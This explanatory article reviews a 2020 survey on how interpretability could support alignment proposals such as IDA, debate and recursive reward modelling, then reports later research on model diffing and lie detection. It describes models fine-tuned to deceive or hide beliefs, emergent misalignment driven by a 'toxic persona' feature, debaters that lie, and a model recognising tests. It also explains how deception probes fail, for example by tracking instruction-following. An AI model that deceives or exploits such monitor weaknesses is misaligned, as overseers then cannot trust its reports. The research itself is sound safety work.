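# "How can Interpretability help Alignment?": the 2020 survey by Robert Kirk, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Flo Dorner

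## The 2020 post and how it sorts interpretability work

*How can Interpretability help Alignment?* surveys how tools for looking inside AI models could support plans for making advanced AI safe. Robert Kirk, Flo Dorner and Tomáš Gavenčiak published it in May 2020 on Kirk's website and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Kirk is now a research scientist on the alignment red team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

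AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what their designers intend, including in situations that never came up in training. It is hard partly because developers don't write a modern system's behaviour by hand. The system is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, and training adjusts the strength of each connection (its weight) until the outputs score well. Developers can watch what the finished model does and still not know why. Interpretability refers to methods for understanding how a trained model works or why it behaved as it did. Many of these methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

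Kirk and colleagues were thinking mainly of agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent chooses actions in an environment, such as a game, and reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error, with a numerical reward for actions that turn out well. Few people were trying to interpret such agents in 2020, and Kirk called the whole field of interpretability very new and "pre-paradigmatic" in the comments under the post. The field has grown a good deal since. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers only the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned, and it has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several smaller organisations.

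### Olah's list and a first attempt at sorting the field

The idea that interpretability might help alignment predates the 2020 post. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described the opinions of Olah, who then led an interpretability group at OpenAI called the Clarity team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) Hubinger cautioned that his post was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs, not a statement by Olah.

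Olah ranked auditing highest. Developers would inspect a model before release and, if it had learned a dangerous substitute for the goal they wanted, discard it and train another. Deliberate design came next. Engineers would improve models by understanding why they work, instead of trying one technique after another against a benchmark. Interpretability could also let people reward or penalise a model for how it reached an answer. Olah and co-authors had warned earlier that a model trained this way might learn only to look right when inspected with the interpretability tool. Olah thought the least likely to succeed was "microscope AI", a model that learns to predict but never acts, which people use by reading what it has learned about the world. Olah mostly agreed with the common view that agents would outcompete it.

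Kirk's group took a different approach in an earlier post, "What is Interpretability?", which grew out of a 2019 research programme on AI safety. The term "interpretability" covers so many methods that the group gave up on a strict definition and sorted the methods by purpose, identifying five goals.

Predicting behaviour means working out what a model will do in a new situation. The prediction may be as narrow as whether an agent in a simple simulated world will smash a red vase, or as broad as whether a model will ever act against human interests. One test the group suggested for an interpretability tool is to have people study a model with it and then, without access to the model, try to construct inputs that produce a chosen behaviour.

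Assurance of properties means trying to establish something general about a model. The strongest form is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the property holds, but weaker evidence also counts. For example, an influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a training example had more or less weight. If the most influential examples are irrelevant to the decision, the model may be relying on a coincidence in its training data.

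Persuasion looks much the same to an outsider, and the group warned against it. The aim of persuasion is to convince somebody, perhaps an auditor, that the model has a property, whether or not it does. The group did not accuse any researcher of wanting this, but cited studies of saliency maps as a sign that it could happen by accident. These pictures highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, and they may look convincing without depending on the model's weights.

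Improving performance and debugging are the more routine goals. A tool may help with the first by exposing gaps in the training data, and with the second by revealing mistakes, such as mislabelled examples, that make the system differ from what its builders thought they had built. Many methods serve none of the five goals directly and instead offer a general sense of understanding. The group doubted that anyone could tell real understanding from the feeling of it until someone put the understanding to use.

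The group also held that an interpretability method normally needs a human in the loop. Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting weights during training, improves performance, but people don't count it as interpretability because no person learns anything from it. Even in automatic verification, where a program does nearly all the work, a human must decide what to verify. The group mentioned that an AI acting on a person's behalf might take the human's place.

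By May 2020 that exception had become one of the main uses. Kirk and colleagues described an AI that inspects another AI's internals and turns what it finds into a training signal, without a human seeing the output. They acknowledged that this departed from their earlier view, called the boundary "a blurry area", and recommended the research whether or not anyone calls it interpretability. The change is larger than their tone suggests. A person reading a tool's output might believe a misleading picture, and using the tool in training means Olah's older warning applies as well, because training pushes the model towards whatever the tool scores well.

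### Questions to settle once and checks to repeat

The survey opens by distinguishing research questions from tasks. "Is it optimal to tell the truth in a debate game?" is a research question. Researchers need to answer it only once, so they can spend a lot of effort on it. Finding out whether an AI will let people switch it off is a task, because developers need a new answer for every AI. A tool for the task has to use few enough resources to run regularly and be strong enough to trust.

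One reader found the distinction hard to follow. Kirk replied that a research question is answered once and for all, while a task is answered "again and again with different inputs each time", though he was not sure that "task" was the right word. The tool makes researchers' work easier when they are answering a research question, but it may have to produce the answer automatically when the task is repeated. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, added that a check used in training must be efficient, or systems trained with it will not be competitive with other AI.

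So a method can work very well for one purpose and be useless for the other. A method that takes a specialist a day to explain one small mechanism may be fast enough to settle a research question, but it is far too slow to check every move in a debate.

Kirk and colleagues then named three broad ways in which interpretability could enable other work. A formal theory of what it means to interpret or understand a program would help fields that need an algorithmic definition, such as open-source game theory, the study of players that can read each other's code. Theoretical work on the tools themselves would cover which general methods are feasible, what they should achieve and where they would stop working. The three thought that mainstream machine learning neglected this work, and they offered their own survey as an example of it. The most immediate way is to learn more from experiments that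 researchers are already running, by looking at what happened inside the models. For that reason, they expected the largest gains for proposals that people can already try with ordinary machine learning tools.

### Four cases

Most of the survey works through four cases. Three are proposals for training AI safely, and the fourth is a danger that could arise under any of them. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) builds stronger AI by repeatedly training a model to imitate an overseer who has earlier models as assistants. In debate, AI systems argue before a judge, in the hope that honest argument wins. In recursive reward modelling, people judge each new AI system with help from systems they have already trained. Their judgements train a reward model, which scores the new system's behaviour during its training. The danger is the mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches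 for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

The cases require different kinds of tools. A comparative method describes how two models differ without fully explaining either. A local method explains one output or action, and a global method describes the model's overall reasoning.

| Case | What the tool has to do | Comparative, local or global | Who or what reads the result |
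|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | Check that each newly trained model remains faithful to its overseer | Comparative | People validating each round |
| Debate | Show what is driving a debater at a given moment, and whether it is lying | Local | The judge, human or AI |
| Recursive reward modelling | Show how successive reward models differ; let a helper AI examine the new system's reasoning and score it | Comparative for the reward models; a view of the system's reasoning for the scoring | Researchers for the comparison; the helper AI for the scoring |
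| Mesa-optimisation | Establish whether an agent contains a mesa-optimiser with the wrong objective, or whether a training process produces them | Global | Researchers, or an automated training process |

A few of these entries are inferences. Kirk and colleagues do not say who reads the result in IDA, and they describe most proposals as "global" without naming mesa-optimisation as one of them.

Their confidence varied from case to case. They found the case for mesa-optimisation one of the most convincing, because that problem is entirely about how training unfolds and how the resulting model reasons. They expected interpretability to help a judge catch lies in a debate, but left the deeper question of whether debate rewards truth or only persuasiveness to game theory and social science. They had a reservation about IDA because a key part of the system is a human or a group of humans, and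 tools for neural networks do not interpret people.

Two more uses apply to any training method. One is auditing, which means inspecting a finished model for misalignment before deployment. Kirk and colleagues rated auditing lower than Olah had, because developers who find a problem this way can only train another model and hope. They thought it unlikely that misaligned models would be rare enough, and retraining quick enough, for this to work.

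The remaining use is Olah's hope that interpretability could turn machine learning into a more rigorous science. Hubinger reports that Olah made the argument by analogy with bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when an analysis is missing. To encourage the change, Olah founded the journal *Distill*, so that researchers could earn academic credit for explaining models, and planned to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to study circuits that nobody designed. Olah accepted that better understanding would probably speed up AI progress too, but bet that the benefits would outweigh this. Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak called the hope a long shot, though a very valuable one if it succeeded.

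All six items are uses for a tool, rather than scenarios for how advanced AI arrives, who builds it or which proposal wins. Kirk and colleagues discuss forecasts only at the end, in their advice on choosing research. A researcher's expectations about when powerful AI will come affect which proposal looks most likely to succeed, and the choice of proposal affects which tools are worth building. They also consider whether mainstream researchers would build those tools anyway, which in 2020 they did not expect.

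### The assumptions underneath

The advice depends on four assumptions, most of which Kirk, Gavenčiak and Dorner put forward as hunches. They supposed that methods for comparing models "might be easier to create" than methods for explaining a single model. Comparison is appealing because, if developers trust the model they started with and can vouch for every change since, they can trust the latest model without understanding all of it. The survey doesn't show that comparison is easier, although Olah's team was already working on the idea under the name "model diffing", according to Hubinger.

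They also assumed that global methods, while harder to build, would be more useful than local ones for most proposals, with debate as the exception. They assumed that machines could use interpretability output, so that a tool could push a model towards alignment during training. They thought reinforcement learning agents were the right thing to study, because AGI would probably resemble them more than models trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples labelled with the right answers. Interpretability tools would have to handle the path-dependence of reinforcement learning and the untrained parts its systems often include, such as a search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. A commenter mildly objected that DeepMind's safety team had some work on agents under way. Kirk agreed, and thought there was more such research than there used to be.

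A companion experiment, published by Ada Böhm and colleagues on 1 June 2020, tested the narrower idea that a network with fewer connections is easier to read. They trained a small network with 26,432 weights to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with more than 95% accuracy. They then pruned it, deleting the least important connections until 539 weights remained, and it still got 90.5% of the test digits right. But when they diagrammed the whole computation, with 963 points and 1,173 links, they learned little from it. They did better by leaving the first layer unpruned, because they could display that layer's weights as small pictures of the pixels each unit responds to. This version kept about 95% of the original weights, reached 93.5% accuracy and was much easier to follow. For example, it showed that the network's score for the digit 2 never changed, so the network answered "2"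 whenever its scores for all the other digits were low enough. The number of weights was therefore a poor measure of readability, which depended on having a good way to display them. The approach also worked on a small reinforcement learning agent that balances a pole on a cart, but it did badly on convolutional networks, the usual design for images, whose diagrams stayed tangled even after heavy pruning.

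In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained sparse language models by gradually forcing most of the weights to zero. The part of the network needed for a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of comparable performance. Such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained an unsolved problem.

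### From uses to scenarios

Shah liked the survey's direction and expected interpretability to be necessary for preventing mesa-optimisers with the wrong objective, but wrote that the ideas would be easier to build on if they were more concrete. The request was fair, because the question "Is this debater lying?" does not specify what counts as a lie, what the tool would measure or what error rate would be acceptable. Kirk and colleagues had conceded part of this, noting that much depends on how one defines "trying to be deceitful".

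The two best-known successors, both from 2022, took different approaches. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, aimed for breadth in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which lists 19 arguments, several of them from Hubinger's post. Nanda added social and political uses that the 2020 survey lacks. Clear evidence of a deceptive model might persuade sceptics or help rivals agree to slow down, and regulators could write better rules if they had tools for checking models. A small discussion group rated "force-multiplier on alignment research" highest, which is close to the use of interpretability for research questions. Checking each round of a recursive scheme such as IDA came fifth, putting interpretability tools directly into training came thirteenth, and regulation came second to last. Nanda described the scores as off-the-cuff, and they are weak evidence of which uses matter,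 but they do show that people in the field disagreed about this. Nanda later stood by the main point, that interpretability could help in many ways, but was undecided about how much researchers gain from thinking about such lists instead of simply doing good science.

Evan R. Murphy's approach was closer to that of Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak, as Murphy acknowledged. In *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century* (2022), Murphy imagined seven best cases for the field, including full understanding of any network, reliable lie detection and a dependable test for mesa-optimisers, and worked out what each would do for a range of alignment proposals. Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak had worked in the opposite order, starting from a proposal and asking what tool it needs. Murphy also asked whether developers could afford to train a system with the tool, and whether the result would be good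 enough for people to want it. The imagined advances helped most with the mesa-optimiser problem. However, the most promising scenarios tended to require nearly perfect versions of techniques that researchers had barely begun to develop, and Murphy noted that even a lie detector with 99% accuracy might be too risky to rely on if the AI is powerful enough.

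## Comparing each new model with the one before it

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and recursive reward modelling, both covered in the 2020 survey, are proposals for building AI in rounds. People can train an AI by demonstrating good work or by grading its attempts, but neither is possible once a task is too hard for people to do or to judge. In both proposals, people address this by using the AI they already have as an assistant while they train the next one.

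### How the two proposals work

IDA begins with a human overseer and a model that imitates the overseer. The guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which summarises a scheme by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, uses a personal assistant as its example. The first model does the job roughly as well as the human but runs much faster, and developers can run many copies of it.

In the amplification step, the human works with those copies. One finds a time for the client's team meetings, another works out what to order for lunch, another balances the budget, and the human combines the results. This group makes better decisions than the human alone, but it is slow and expensive. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the group's answers directly. The human then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. If H is the human and Aₜ is the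 model after round t, then

Aₜ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₜ)).

Either step can go wrong. The new model might behave differently from the group it should imitate, or the group might end up pursuing something harmful even if every member behaves well.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the scheme on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program took the human's place, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real tasks this way.

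*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling. People judge an AI's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI is trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model. That AI then helps people judge the next one. Suppose developers want an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading whole novels would take too long, so they first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. People grade the novels with this help, and their grades train the reward model for the novel-writing AI.

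The grading has to cover everything that matters. If people and their assistants overlook one aspect of the novels, the novelist may handle it in any way. Leike and colleagues considered the scheme a form of iterated amplification, and left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the system it helps to train.

So under each proposal, developers have to check the new model in every round. In IDA they check whether the distilled model is faithful to its overseer, and in recursive reward modelling whether the new reward model still rewards what people care about.

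### The argument for trusting the last model

Kirk and colleagues thought that these checks could be comparative. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. The developers trust the first model.
2. In every later round, they validate the change from the old model to the new one.
3. A validated change to a trustworthy model produces another trustworthy model.
4. So they can trust the last model, even if nobody fully understands it in isolation.

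Leike and colleagues made a similar comparison with mathematical induction, on condition that errors do not build up without limit.

Kirk and colleagues write that the first model is trusted "by assumption". This matters because a comparison reveals only what has changed. If the first model has a fault and every successor inherits it, no comparison in the series will show it.

The validation also has to be very reliable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each round has an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful change that passes the check. The chance of at least one such change in 20 rounds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To bring the total below 1%, developers would have to reduce the chance per round to about 1 in 2,000. Real rounds would probably not be independent. A model that has picked up a harmful change helps oversee the next round, and the next comparison may miss the damage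 because both models now have it. Leike and colleagues hoped for the opposite effect, in which several agents cross-check one another and later rounds dampen earlier mistakes.

A model may not be trustworthy even if every change leading to it was validated. A check will normally allow small changes, and 20 small changes in the same direction may add up to a large one. Developers would need to compare the latest model with the first one as well as with the one just before it.

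Kirk and colleagues' reservation about the human part of IDA still applies, though a little less strongly, because Christiano and colleagues train a second network to predict how the human splits questions and combines answers. This network then replaces the human when producing training data. Researchers could inspect this network, but they would still have to show that it imitates the person faithfully.

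The main check has the same problem, because the overseer in IDA is a person working with many copies of a model, so there is no single network to compare with the distilled model. Researchers can compare Aₜ with Aₜ₊₁, but those two should differ, since each round is meant to improve the model. Developers can learn what changed by comparing the two models' internals, but not whether the overseer would have wanted the change. The comparison is easier in recursive reward modelling because both reward models are networks, though they score different tasks and some of the differences between them will be intended.

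### Subtracting activations

Model diffing, the comparison of two related models, has become an active research area since 2020. Most studies compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The simplest method is to feed the same text into both models and subtract one set of activations from the other.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad medical or financial advice, some played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had come to prefer cats after training only on lists of numbers. The team ran 10,000 passages of web text through each pair of models and averaged the difference in activations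 halfway through the network over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words).

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference still revealed it. When the team magnified this difference, added it to the cat model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

The team then gave such results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. The agent could send the models up to five test prompts, and it identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. The best agent without the activation results managed only 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. Few descriptions got the specific details right. The agent with the activation results earned high marks for 30% of the models, and the best agent without them earned high marks for 1%.

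These results are impressive, but the task was probably easier than a real check would be. The team suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting, since each model's training examples all shared a theme. The traces faded when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, and when the two were mixed in equal parts, the agents could no longer reliably name even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat-tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no trace. A round of IDA would resemble chat-tuning more than fine-tuning on a single theme, because Christiano and colleagues require questions broad enough to cover every sub-question the human might ask.

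### Crosscoders and false discoveries

Crosscoders look for finer differences. They build on the sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, or dictionary, of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations and ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as a joke or a request for a summary. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. For each model it approximates the activations h on a text x as

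h(x) ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ.

Here fⱼ(x) is how strongly feature j is active. Both models share this value, but each has its own direction dⱼ and constant b. If dⱼ is near zero in length in the original model but not in the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning seems to have added the feature.

Features that seem new in a model often already existed in the one before it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version. The team then measured how well each feature could help explain the original model's activations, and found that most were present there too.

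The fault came from the crosscoder's training, which penalises the combined length of each feature's two directions to keep the description short. A concept that was already in the original model can look new if it matters less there, because the penalty can shrink its direction in that model to zero. It can also look new if the crosscoder describes it in the original model through a combination of other features.

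The team removed most of the false discoveries with another training rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and drops the penalty on length. To test the remaining features, they added them to the original model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. The half that looked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions at the start of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. The entire dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over full replies, so the crosscoder did not capture much of what chat-tuning had changed.

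Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret because they tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that even the improved crosscoders may still produce false positives, and recommends treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses.

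### Emergent misalignment

The best example of diffing applied to a safety problem is research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect at OpenAI by training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

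They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning, measured on 44 test prompts, and kept the top 1,000. They then artificially strengthened each of these, watched how the model's behaviour changed, and picked out the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text activates on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

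The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the team's behavioural test detected no misalignment until the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer checking a round of training would want this kind of signal.

Wang and colleagues admitted that their case was relatively easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, they could reproduce it at will, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona was still among the top 100 features. But they didn't know how well the later step, finding which features cause harm, would work without a known misbehaviour to measure.

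Their explanation is also a problem for the trust argument. They think GPT-4o probably learned its unpleasant characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning only made them more prominent. If so, a first model can pass every behavioural test and still contain characters that could cause misalignment later.

An IDA check would also have to separate harmful changes from the many intended ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) partly addresses this by using a comparison that cancels out features that shift only because of the subject matter.

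### Comparing successive and rival models

By 2026 researchers were comparing models that differ by much more than a short fine-tuning run. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers using a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for American exceptionalism. They had expected ideological features like these, but they hadn't expected to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

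Most of the supposedly exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some useful ones disappeared when the pair retrained the crosscoder from a different random start. They recommend the method for a first screening, followed by other tests. They also had trouble with it in preliminary comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, a case closer to what IDA needs.

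Other teams compare the models' outputs rather than their internals. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to two models, and looks for consistent differences in the responses. For example, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm.

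### Whether comparison has proved easier

Google DeepMind also ran the most direct test of the 2020 hunch that comparing models might be easier than explaining one. The team trained subtle behaviors into a model, such as making answers about 10% longer or changing the indentation of Python code. An agent with access to both the altered model and the original nearly always did better than a similar agent with access to only the altered model. When the behaviors were more obvious, the single-model agent often did well enough.

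In another trial, the comparing agent examined a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The agent reported several real differences from the original model but missed this assumption. Google DeepMind attributed the miss to the test model, because its training had also caused more noticeable changes. That may be fair to the agent, but real training also changes many things at once, and a safety check has to find the harmful change among them.

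This evidence supports comparing models more than it supports interpretability, because the agent read only their outputs. Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model summarising the differences between two models' answers did about as well overall as a method based on sparse autoencoders. *Diff Mining* (2026) falls between these two approaches. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token, which can reveal a change that their answers don't show.

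Comparing two models has therefore proved easier than analysing one alone in some cases, mainly where the change is narrow or where a subtle habit is noticeable only next to the original. This has not been shown for broad training, and in 2025 Minder and colleagues wrote only that diffing "could be" more tractable than analysing a full model. Comparison also still requires the work of explaining a single model. Wang and colleagues needed a dictionary of GPT-4o's features before they could see which had changed, and then had to interpret the ones they found.

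None of these studies used model diffing inside IDA or recursive reward modelling. The closest example of a round-by-round check comes from ordinary model development. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to track how behaviour that depends on recognising a test emerged during training.

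## Detecting lies and training on what is detected

IDA and recursive reward modelling give people AI assistants to help them judge work they couldn't judge alone. Debate gives them two AIs that argue with each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while they were at OpenAI.

### How debate works

Two debaters see a question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, then a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and the debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves.

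The scheme relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers are below a million, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. So Alice does best by giving the right total at the start.

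In general, Alice has a winning case on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

That is, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), Alice has a further answer (x₂), and so on until the judge H accepts. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a finished answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. They called this an analogy, since real debaters won't play perfectly and human judges have biases.

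Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture and identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, though, while debaters who argue in words can make false claims.

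Later results with language models are mixed. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can help when the debaters quote from a passage that the judge cannot see, but earlier work found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one comparison debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

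Kirk and colleagues expected interpretability to help the judge in individual debates by showing whether a debater is lying or presenting its evidence dishonestly. They did not expect it to settle whether debate rewards truth in general.

Lie detection can't catch every false claim, because a debater may sincerely believe something false. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that debaters might not know whether their claims were true, but thought that catching attempts to deceive would still be useful. They suggested tools that trace a statement back to the training data behind it and tools that read the debater's activations.

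### Tracing a statement to its training data

The most direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of examples. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model:

I(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*).

Here x is the training example and θ* is the list of the trained model's weights. L(x, θ*) is the loss on x, a measure of how badly the model predicts that example. f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the debater's statement. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes as each weight changes slightly, and the superscript T turns the gradient on its side so that the multiplication works. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change,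 and H⁻¹ is its inverse. (This H has nothing to do with the judge.)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of the loss measures how the loss on the example changes with the weights. Multiplying it by −H⁻¹ gives how far the weights would move if the example counted for slightly more in training. The gradient of f converts that movement into a change in the output. For example, if a model has a single weight, with ∇L = −2, H = 4 and ∇f = 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. The positive result means that counting the example more in training would make the statement more likely.

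In Kirk and colleagues' example, a judge ranks a debater's past games by their influence on its current statement. If the debater lied and won in the most influential game, it is more likely to be lying now.

This clue is reasonable but weak. The old game may rank highly because it concerned the same subject or used similar wording. The judge also needs to know that the debater lied in that game, although the lie fooled the judge at the time. Researchers would know this in an experiment where they had assigned the false side themselves, but often not in real use. The formula is also hard to apply because it assumes a fixed training set, while debaters generate new games as they learn.

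Kirk later co-wrote one of the larger studies of influence functions in language models, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The study covered two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers ranked 5 million documents from its original training text by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems.

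The larger model's 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. For the smaller model, the figures were 55% and 7.4%. The influential documents for mathematics tended to demonstrate a method. On problems about the slope of a line, for example, the larger model's top 100 always included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one problem usually influenced others of the same type.

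The study gives some reason to trust the rankings. When the team removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. But the results are discouraging for a debate judge. Debaters mostly reason rather than recall facts, so the ranking might return many texts about how to argue and no single revealing lie. The study also left out the models' fine-tuning data, which is probably where a debater would have learned that lying is rewarded.

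Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Ranking the entire original training text for a single answer would take about as much computation as the training itself, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample. A record of past debates would be much smaller, but the judge would need a new ranking for every suspicious statement.

### Reading deception from activations

Kirk and colleagues' other suggestion was to let the judge see which parts of a debater are active as it speaks and learn which patterns accompany lying. They compared this to "an MRI for a neural network". The usual tool for this today is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

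To train one, researchers collect honest and dishonest examples, run them through the model and record the activations h at one layer. They then fit

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability of deception. At the end they choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

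Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known probe of this kind. They showed a model true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart. They reported that it flagged at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of honest ones.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute. They found that the released code set the threshold from single tokens, although the probe scores whole answers. When they corrected this, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

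The team then tested this probe and three other detectors on 31 open-weight models instructed to lie about facts they knew. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is encouraging because the detectors will matter most for advanced systems.

Lies that came from training were much harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One treated its user as a woman, choosing feminine forms when translating into French, but answered that it did not know the user's gender when asked. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.52 on these. The team's own probe, which reads a model's activations as it answers yes or no to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

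An AI that read the models' written reasoning did best, scoring 0.82. The comparison favoured it because the team had kept only cases where the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors might contribute to a wider investigation but could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

### What the probes are detecting

A probe can score well by picking up something that accompanies lying in its training data. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests that separate lying from the things that accompany it. In one test, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes did worse than chance on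 this test, because they were largely tracking whether the answer followed the instruction.

The team also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The Goldowsky-Dill probe seemed to work well until the team placed the true and false answers after the same description of the character. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, then fell from 0.862 to 0.438, apparently because the probe had relied on the description.

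This weakness would matter in a debate. A debater assigned the false side is following instructions, so a probe that detects obedience rather than honesty might classify its false statements as honest. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which obeying the instruction meant giving a false answer, and it scored at least 0.976 on all their tests with Llama. They expect that other misleading cues remain to be found.

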